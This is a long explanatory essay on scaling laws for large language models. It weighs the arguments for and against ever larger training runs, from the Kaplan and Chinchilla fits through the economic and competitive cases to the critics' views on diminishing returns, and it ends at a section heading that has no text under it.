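# Scaling at all costs: the arguments for and against ever more compute and data in frontier AI

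## What scaling means, and what the strategy claims

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, the amount of data it learns from, and the computation used to train it. Since about 2020, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at the time of their release) have mostly bet that larger training runs on more data will keep producing better models. They base this bet on scaling laws, which are measured regularities in the error a model makes when it predicts text. Much of the disagreement over scaling begins with how much can be inferred from that error.

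### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Before training, engineers split a large collection of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program calculates how each parameter would have to change to give the token that actually came next a little more probability, then adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the result as a compression of the data's distribution into the model, with a fidelity that depends partly on the model's capacity.

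The score is the loss, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers run the model on text it did not train on, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

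Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the training compute, C, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A simple approximation ties them together, and its source is the paper that began the whole subject, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6ND

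The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but it is still close. When DeepMind researchers later counted every operation for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

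With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory can double a model's size only by halving the amount of training text, because C depends on the product of the two.

### The first laws, and what was wrong with them

Kaplan's team, at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by 0.95, whatever the starting size. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. The team saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end, though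 they noted that the loss would have to level off before reaching zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated how to divide training compute between model size and data. In its fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data grows only as C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore build a model about five and a half times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. The field followed this advice when it built DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

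Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this advice was badly off. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and estimated the best allocation of compute in three ways. In the easiest to picture, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes on as much text as the budget allowed, and compared their final loss. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text. Across nine budgets, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. This came to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21 trillion for one with 1 trillion.

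By that standard Gopher, with about one token per parameter, was far too large for its data. DeepMind tested this by using roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion) and more than four times its training text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and did better on all but four of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. It also took much less compute to run. The comparison isn't perfect, because it covers a single pair of large models and Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). But the gap is wide, and DeepMind had predicted that the smaller model would do better before seeing the results.

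Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the first study had gone wrong because Kaplan's team had not scheduled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to suit the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by rebuilding the Kaplan experiment and correcting one problem at a time. On one web dataset, the exponent for model size began at 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before a correction of their own. It fell to 0.71 after counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the original had ignored, and to 0.60 after shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of training so long that the smallest models barely got past it. Matching the decay of the learning rate to each run, which addressed the suspected cause, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning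 the optimiser separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value, without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly with algebra. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers, out of its parameter count. This table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but makes up most of a very small one's. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla law as true, simulated training runs at Kaplan's model sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Measuring at that scale and counting that way would therefore give roughly Kaplan's result even if Chinchilla was right.

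The power laws held up, but the advice on how to spend a budget turned out to be wrong. Laboratories fit scaling laws to runs they can afford to repeat, then use them to plan runs they can afford only once. In this case, an accounting convention that looked harmless in small models led to several very expensive misallocations.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's team also fitted a single equation to the loss of all their runs:

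L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove. Text is partly unpredictable. Many continuations are reasonable after "she ordered a", so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. A/N^0.34 is the penalty for a model of finite size, which can only approximate the ideal predictor. It shrinks as the number of parameters grows. B/D^0.28 is the penalty for finite training, because the model has seen only a sample of text and made a limited number of adjustments. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which scaling can lower.

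The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the equation again. The original fit described the points poorly, partly because the paper had rounded the exponents and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The corrected version is

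L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Chinchilla itself provides a check on the correction. At the best allocation, moving a little compute from size to data doesn't lower the loss, and because the two exponents are so close, the two penalties should be about equal. On the refit, Chinchilla's are 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data, for a total loss of about 1.97. Gopher's are 0.050 and 0.132, for a total of about 2.00, so most of its remaining room for improvement was in more data. With the original constants, Chinchilla's penalties are 0.085 and 0.142, which would mean that DeepMind had trained it on too little data too. This is why the original equation implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in conflict with the team's other two methods, while the refit gives about 20.

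The two exponents are close, which is also why a fixed ratio works as a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio changes with compute only to the extent that the exponents differ.

The ratio of twenty tokens per parameter is not universal, though. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys published scaling studies that disagree on the ratio, and traces such differences to choices in the equation, the training set-up and the optimiser. Laboratories do not aim for the ratio either, because it minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users has reason to train a smaller model far beyond this ratio, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate practice. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter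 Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

### What ten times the compute buys

If a laboratory always divides its budget optimally, the two penalties shrink together and the reducible loss follows a power law in compute alone. Its exponent is the product of the formula's two exponents divided by their sum. Pearce and Song give it as 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the refit.

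Ten to the power of −0.155 is 0.70, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times the compute (88 or 91, depending on how one rounds the exponents). On the refit, ten times the compute removes 34%, and halving the loss takes about 49 times the compute. The 49 is uncertain because Besiroglu's team report a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent, and shifting both by that much in the same direction changes the result to about 40 or about 62.

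| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, fit of Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss left, refit of Besiroglu and colleagues | Total loss on the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.97 |
| 10 | 70% | 66% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 49% | 44% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 34% | 29% | 1.86 |

The percentages fall steadily, which is what people mean when they say that the law "holds". But the gain per unit of compute drops sharply. On the refit, each unit of compute in the second tenfold step yields about a fifteenth of the gain that a unit yielded in the first. Both descriptions fit the same curve, but scaling laws are usually drawn on logarithmic axes, which make the steady fall in percentages far easier to see than the drop in gains per unit.

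Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) gives a much higher figure, calculating that on Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes a million times the compute (2^20). The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the total loss, because Kaplan's equation has no irreducible term. The figures of 49 and 90 refer only to the part of the loss above the floor, E. On the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because E makes up about nine-tenths of it. Ord also reads the bend in DeepMind's loss curve as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law. That is true of total loss, but a curve that approaches a floor has to bend, so the bend alone is no evidence that the part above the floor has become harder to reduce.

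Intuition is a poor guide to how much a given drop in loss matters. A fall from 1.97 to 1.92 looks trivial. But by the essay's estimates, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, which on these exponents roughly halves the reducible loss (only roughly, since OpenAI did not train GPT-3 at the Chinchilla ratio). Few people who used those models thought the improvements trivial. Ord does not dispute this. He calls the laws "poor but predictable scaling", and in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) his worry is that the steady gains come from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot keep increasing forever.

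All of this describes pretraining on text that the model mostly sees once. Repeating scarce data changes the curve. Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning when the model is used have their own scaling curves.

### Three claims under one name

Ord distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that "scaling works" or that "scaling is over."

One claim is the scaling law, under which a model's loss on unseen text from the same source as its training data falls along a fitted curve as parameters, data and compute grow. A laboratory can check this by training a larger model and comparing its loss with the prediction.

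Another claim, about what companies do, is that training compute is still growing at a particular rate. That growth depends on budgets, chips and electricity. Even if the scaling law held exactly, companies might not build the next model on the curve because it would cost too much to train or to serve to customers.

The strategy also claims that each further tenfold increase in compute produces something people want. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with proving a theorem or repairing a program. A model might predict forum comments slightly better and be no more useful to anyone. A small drop in loss could also bring an ability with large commercial value, in which case each increase in compute could bring in more money than the last, even while reducing loss by less.

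Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The scaling law can hold even if a product disappoints, and a smooth loss curve does not show that the next data centre will pay for itself. Ord, for example, thinks the law may well continue to hold without a break. His doubts concern the growth of pretraining runs and the practical return on them, so a plot of falling loss does not address them.

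### Scaling at all costs

"Scaling at all costs" is the strategy of putting growth in compute and data ahead of caution and of other uses of money and research effort. A company that spends tens of billions on training isn't following this strategy if it would delay a run to finish safety work or give up some of its chips to test an unproven method, whereas a much poorer company that would do neither is.

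The label "scaling at all costs" comes mostly from critics, and "at all costs" implies disapproval. Ord, a measured critic, writes of "compute scaling" instead. People inside the laboratories express confidence in the same policy and describe it as an investment. *Scaling Laws for LLMs* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that with a large dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". OpenAI has presented its spending as a cycle that recovers its costs, in which compute produces better models, better models bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute.

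The scaling laws alone do not justify the strategy, which also assumes that compute can keep growing and that each increase is worth its price. According to Forethought's essay, the laws impressed Sutskever and Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors who now runs Anthropic, because they saw room to raise spending thousands of times over and a possible prize large enough to justify it. Even if they were right on both points, loss curves don't show whether the next tenfold increase is a better use of money, people and time than the alternatives, which include waiting and researching methods that learn more from less.

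## The case for continuing to scale

The people who favour continued scaling rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their essays and posts, it runs like this:

1. Over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation beat methods that relied on human expertise. Computation keeps getting more plentiful. So the method to back is one that keeps improving as compute grows.
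2. Text carries traces of whatever produced it, including facts, reasoning and people's intentions. A model can keep improving its predictions only by learning more about those things. So next-token prediction is a method of the right kind, and a lower loss means a more capable model.
3. Each tenfold increase in resources adds a roughly constant amount of intelligence, but each addition is worth more than the one before. So exponentially growing investment can pay for itself.
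4. Rivals can reason the same way, and they are only months behind. A company that stops first loses its place, and having too few chips costs more than having too many. So no company should stop alone.

A company without rivals could accept the arguments from history, compression and economics and still scale slowly. Competition gives companies a reason to scale quickly, and it can keep them spending even when their managers doubt that the spending is worthwhile.

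### The lesson from history

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew his argument from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from playing themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with very few built-in assumptions replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

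Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. If that were true, adding human expertise would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, computation gets so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it overtake hand-crafted ones. Human expertise helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the added complexity makes the program harder to scale. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

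The record in those four fields is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how far the pattern extends, because Sutton picked prominent successes and did not count the general methods that performed poorly however much compute they got. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern and asks what range of problems it holds for. One possible answer is that it holds where success is fairly easy to check, as it is in all four fields. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a transcript either matches the recording or doesn't. Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled*, an essay in favour of scaling, similarly concludes that the main question is whether there are valuable fields where success is hard to verify.

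The laboratories' strategy also differs from the process Sutton describes. He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which benefits anyone who waits, whereas a laboratory that spends ten times as much this year is paying to have the extra computation sooner. His argument is not specific to language models either. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", and training on human writing arguably gives a model what people have already discovered.

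The essayist Gwern made the case for scaling language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design. Gwern had expected the gains from size to shrink by about 100 billion parameters, but they didn't. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern came to accept the strong scaling hypothesis, the view that once researchers have an architecture that scales, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data.

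Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one. A laboratory that believed this would also buy a lot of chips, but it would use more of them to look for new methods and fewer to enlarge its existing model.

### Why prediction might require understanding

A model that predicts text can also compress it. Standard coding methods give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, so a token the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. The average code length is therefore the loss converted into bits, and a loss of 2.0 nats per token means about 2.9 bits per token. To compress the text further, a model has to find regularities it has missed, and advocates of scaling argue that many of these come from the world the text describes.

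In Gwern's account, a program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings that down to about 5, learning spelling and vocabulary to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to under 3. By about 2 bits the sentences have started to make sense. From there the gains shrink while the things to be learned get harder. In Gwern's example, a model has to choose "he" or "she" in a sentence saying that Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. Always choosing the right pronoun, rather than guessing, would save less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead saves even less. Gwern estimates that humans need about 0.7 bits. If so, "the last bits are deepest", as Gwern puts it, and the small gap between a good model and a human would contain most of what people call understanding.

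GPT-3 appears to have cut GPT-2's loss by roughly a quarter, rather than by half as Gwern wrote. Gwern compared a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in natural-log units, in which GPT-2's loss is about 2.3. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument for scaling, since a smaller fall in loss brought the same jump in ability.

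In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the argument officially. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, most of what modern AI can do comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. In this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out the compressor's latent abilities. OpenAI therefore tracks the loss on held-out data as its main measure of this underlying intelligence, and Pachocki matches the fall in loss to a series of new abilities, from fluent conversation to research mathematics. The team that built GPT-4.5 had thought about pretraining in the same way, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* connects this view to the large changes in behaviour that can follow a small improvement in loss.

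The argument is very hard to refute as a claim about perfect prediction. A model that could predict the next line of any proof as well as its author would have to know a lot of mathematics. But no laboratory will train a perfect predictor, and the argument doesn't establish how much compute and data a useful approximation would take. Gwern saw this problem and listed several ways the idea could have failed. Training might have needed more text than exists. Models might have used all their capacity on facts and surface patterns, or some abilities might have required a different architecture. Computer science already has algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Gwern found the reasoning insufficient on its own and was persuaded by GPT-3.

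Pachocki's evidence is also a track record, and he stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions how much the loss explains, since everything about these models improves over time, and loss and ability would move together even if they were only loosely connected. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it misses chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

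Even if lower loss is what matters, compute is only one way to lower it. In a summary that Zvi quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI says that clever ideas lower the loss and that better models are better at producing them, but he doesn't mention compute. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in its loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute investment together, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. So the compression argument supports whatever lowers loss most cheaply, which may or may not be a bigger training run.

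### Altman's three observations

In his February blog post *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) makes the economic case for scaling. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which leads to much more use, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He concludes that OpenAI sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

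The logarithm follows from the scaling laws if intelligence is defined as minus the logarithm of reducible loss. On the original Chinchilla fit, reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.155, where C is training compute. Intelligence then grows as 0.155 × log C, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Altman doesn't define a unit of intelligence, though, and customers might not notice the gain from another tenfold increase.

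Most of the weight therefore falls on the claim about value. If value grew only in proportion to intelligence, each tenfold increase in spending would buy the same fixed amount of value, and it would soon stop being worth the money. If value grew exponentially, each step would multiply it by a constant factor, and the investment would keep pace with its cost only if that factor were at least ten. "Super-exponential" means that the factor itself keeps growing, so it should pass ten sooner or later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successive tenfold steps multiply value by 3, 9, 27 and 81:

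| Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 59,049 | 5.9 |

Someone who believes in this curve can lose money on three generations of models and still be right to build a fourth. The losses would look much the same, though, if the payoff in the last row never arrived. Altman calls the claim an observation, but it is a forecast, because he offers no measurement of the curve.

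Altman's argument also concerns value to society as a whole, while investors receive only what the company can charge. Falling prices make it harder for them to profit, because a model whose abilities will sell for a tenth as much next year has to earn back its cost quickly. Altman says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, far more than the 20- or 30-fold implied by his rule that prices fall tenfold each year. In September 2025 he made the narrower, more easily checked claim that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue".

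### The cost of stopping first

Inverted Passion argues that however much compute a laboratory has, a competitor with more can solve a wider range of problems. Investors prefer scaling because it is more predictable than relying on scientific genius, since factories can produce more chips on demand. A laboratory's advantage in compute can also compound if it uses its spare compute to search for better algorithms.

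Supporters of scaling also argue that having too few chips is worse than having too many. A company with too many has wasted money but can still use the surplus for experiments or for serving customers, while one with too few has to choose between serving its users and training its next model. OpenAI seems to have faced this choice in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the necessary chips at the start of that year. Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining with GPT-5 would have tied up about half of them for three months, which You says "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for the previous model. Transformer says this was also because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

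The competitive argument for scaling works only if heavy spending puts a company among the leaders. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model takes, and judges that the spending is not bringing three of them success. A market leader also has much more to lose from a failed bet on scaling than OpenAI did in 2020. Gwern thought at the time that OpenAI would have nothing to regret if its bet failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

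This part of the case depends more than any other on what competitors do. If they all slowed down together, most of the reason to continue would disappear. Laboratory leaders said something close to this in late 2026. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He also asked Congress for a legal speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

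Earlier that month Pachocki had proposed that developers not push loss below common limits until they could monitor their models better, and Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki expects further new abilities as loss falls, and perhaps a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Both he and Amodei worry that progress will outrun the work on safety, and neither argued for restraint because returns had flattened.

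Anthropic's delay shows that a company can pause on its own, at least briefly, but it's weak evidence of a general slowdown. In a stock-market filing quoted by Zvi, Anthropic said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that, according to one group, the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

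### If a power law is not a law of nature

People who favour scaling can point out that the fitted line has held up outside the range where researchers first measured it, even though no physical principle requires loss to keep falling along it. Kaplan's team fitted theirs to models less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and GPT-3 still landed close to it. Two years later, Gwern wrote in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, "The curves have not bent". Moore's law was never a law of nature either, and companies that planned around it did well for decades. A laboratory deciding on its next model also needs the line to hold for only one more step.

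This is a good reply for loss and for the next step in scale, but it is weaker for larger extrapolations. In 2020 Gwern extended the curve by another factor of 1,000 in compute, which lowered the predicted loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. The formula, like Kaplan's, had no term for irreducible loss, so it could not have revealed a floor. When asked what a model could do at a loss of about 1.24, Gwern answered, "I don't know". Data centres also take years to build, so a company may have to pay for the step after next before it has seen the results of the next one.

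The claims in the case differ in kind, and so does the evidence that should count against them:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General methods that use more compute win | Regularity in four fields | An important field where expertise keeps winning as compute grows |
| Loss falls predictably with compute | Regularity where tested, extrapolation beyond | A well-run larger model that lands far above the curve |
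| Lower loss brings new abilities | Regularity seen in hindsight | A large fall in loss with little new ability |
| Value grows faster than cost | Extrapolation | Successive models that earn less and less per unit of compute, with no recovery |
| Stopping first loses ground | Depends on competitors | Rivals that also stop, or a company that pauses and keeps its place |

Few advocates of scaling have said in advance what would change their minds. Ilya Sutskever did change his, at least about pretraining. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that in November 2024 he said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. It also notes that his new company had far less money than its competitors, and so had an interest in his saying this. Noam Brown of OpenAI saw cost as the limit. He asked whether anyone would really train models for hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that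 "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down".

Pachocki's position is harder to test. He expects the fall in loss to slow as it approaches the unknown floor, and smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may well be right, but then a flattening loss curve could not be evidence against his view. The test would have to be whether new abilities keep appearing. An early sceptic's *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's recent models have answered open mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

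## The case that returns are flattening

Critics of scaling often make two arguments together. The first is about cost: bigger training runs produce better models, but each improvement takes so much more compute that the money would do more good elsewhere. The second is that current models lack something, such as reliability or a grasp of the physical world, that no amount of compute will supply. A person can accept either argument without the other, since a model could be profitable enough to justify its cost and still be unreliable.

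### The cost argument

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought begins with a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. When linear gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists usually take it as a sign of brute force. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says of the similar trend in loss, "I would say that is quite bad scaling". He infers that much better ways of learning may exist, since people become intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text.

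Ord doesn't think better algorithms change this, because a saving in compute shifts the curve without making it any less steep. That is correct for a single year, but the savings repeat. In the estimates he uses, training compute grows fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. If ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, those savings add the same amount of ability every year, with no extra chips. On these figures, progress would continue at about 40% of its current rate even if training runs stopped growing, provided researchers could keep finding savings without ever larger experiments.

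The cost argument doesn't imply that progress will stop, and Ord doesn't claim it will. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expects compute growth to become about half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. He also leaves open the possibility that new forms of scaling will keep replacing exhausted ones, as happened with Moore's law.

A flattening benchmark curve is weaker evidence of poor returns than it looks, because accuracy can't go above 100% and the curve has to flatten eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that the curve's shape depends on how difficult the questions are, which benchmark designers seldom plan.

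Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put prices on the gains. OpenAI had fitted a power law to its models' success on 23 programming problems. Lohn converted compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and extended the curve:

| Training cost | Share of attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
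| $100 million (GPT-4) | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 91% |

A system that adapted GPT-4 for programming already held the record on this benchmark, at 94.4%. Lohn calculated that matching it through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. He concluded that ingenuity can outperform large investments, though he thought even small gains might justify their price if they made a valuable ability possible.

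The trillion-dollar figure is uncertain because it lies four orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the data. A power law in the logarithm of the success rate, drawn through the first two rows, gives about 94% at $1 trillion, nearly the record. Lohn's curve levels off sooner, so a difference of three percentage points determines whether matching the record would cost one or two trillion dollars or hundreds of times more.

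The comparison between GPT-4 and the adapted system is much more reliable. GPT-4 scored 67% on the full benchmark, so the adaptation added about 27 points. On Lohn's curve, spending ten times as much on training adds only about six. But the adapted system needed GPT-4, and Lohn presumes the same techniques would do even better with a larger model.

Larger models also cost more per use. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 100 times the compute has about ten times the parameters, so Lohn estimates that it costs about ten times as much to run.

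Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between compute and performance is too uncertain and changeable to plan around. She points out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and that Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Many of the techniques behind recent progress, such as fine-tuning on instructions and letting a model look up documents, add little training compute. She also argues that scaling laws predict pretraining loss fairly well but are unreliable for the tasks people care about. Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts* quotes her as saying that "our scaling laws don't actually equip us to know what is coming". She concludes that laboratories that rely entirely on compute are neglecting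 other methods.

Her doubt about prediction has some support. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. The examples of small models are weaker evidence. They compare models by parameter count, but training a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that methods improved, but not what a larger model would gain from the same methods.

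Some of Hooker's alternatives also depend on scale. One is letting models compute for longer before they answer, which is another way of spending on chips. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one that someone still has to train. Hooker has a commercial interest in the conclusion too, because her company, Adaption, is betting against what its investor Mozilla Ventures calls "brute-force AI".

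### Whether the gains are worth the price

The main reply to the cost argument is Altman's claim that value rises faster than capability, and Forethought's essay concedes that it might. Ord writes that financial returns could scale well even though technical measures of quality scale badly. He adds that if returns grew faster than spending, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could. The industry looks roughly like that, but it would look the same if investors merely believed in such returns.

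*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that value could jump at a threshold. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem in one attempt and a $100 query could not, the thousandfold increase in cost might be worth it. The post's author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist. If they do, a smooth curve of average accuracy would be a poor guide to the value of the last few points.

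OpenAI has offered more direct evidence in two graphs showing its compute and revenue each roughly tripling every year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord accepts the figures but doubts that the compute caused the revenue. That would require revenue to have stayed almost exactly proportional to compute while OpenAI's training methods and market changed. He finds it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. He also doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

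Ben West, who raised the graphs with Ord, considered a simple alternative in which AI labour is worth an ordinary hourly wage. A model that can do tasks twice as long is then worth twice as much, which isn't enough if compute costs more than double. West calls this an implausible simplification. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can finish half of it, because the customer no longer has to hire someone for the rest.

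Neither side has measured how revenue scales with compute, which would settle this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* calls for more research on the question and notes that if revenue from scaling is bounded, the gap in compute between the largest models and the rest may shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) go further in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, arguing that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with little advantage in capability. If they are right, a company could keep improving its models and still lose money, because competitors' cheaper models would be nearly as good.

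### What scale might not supply

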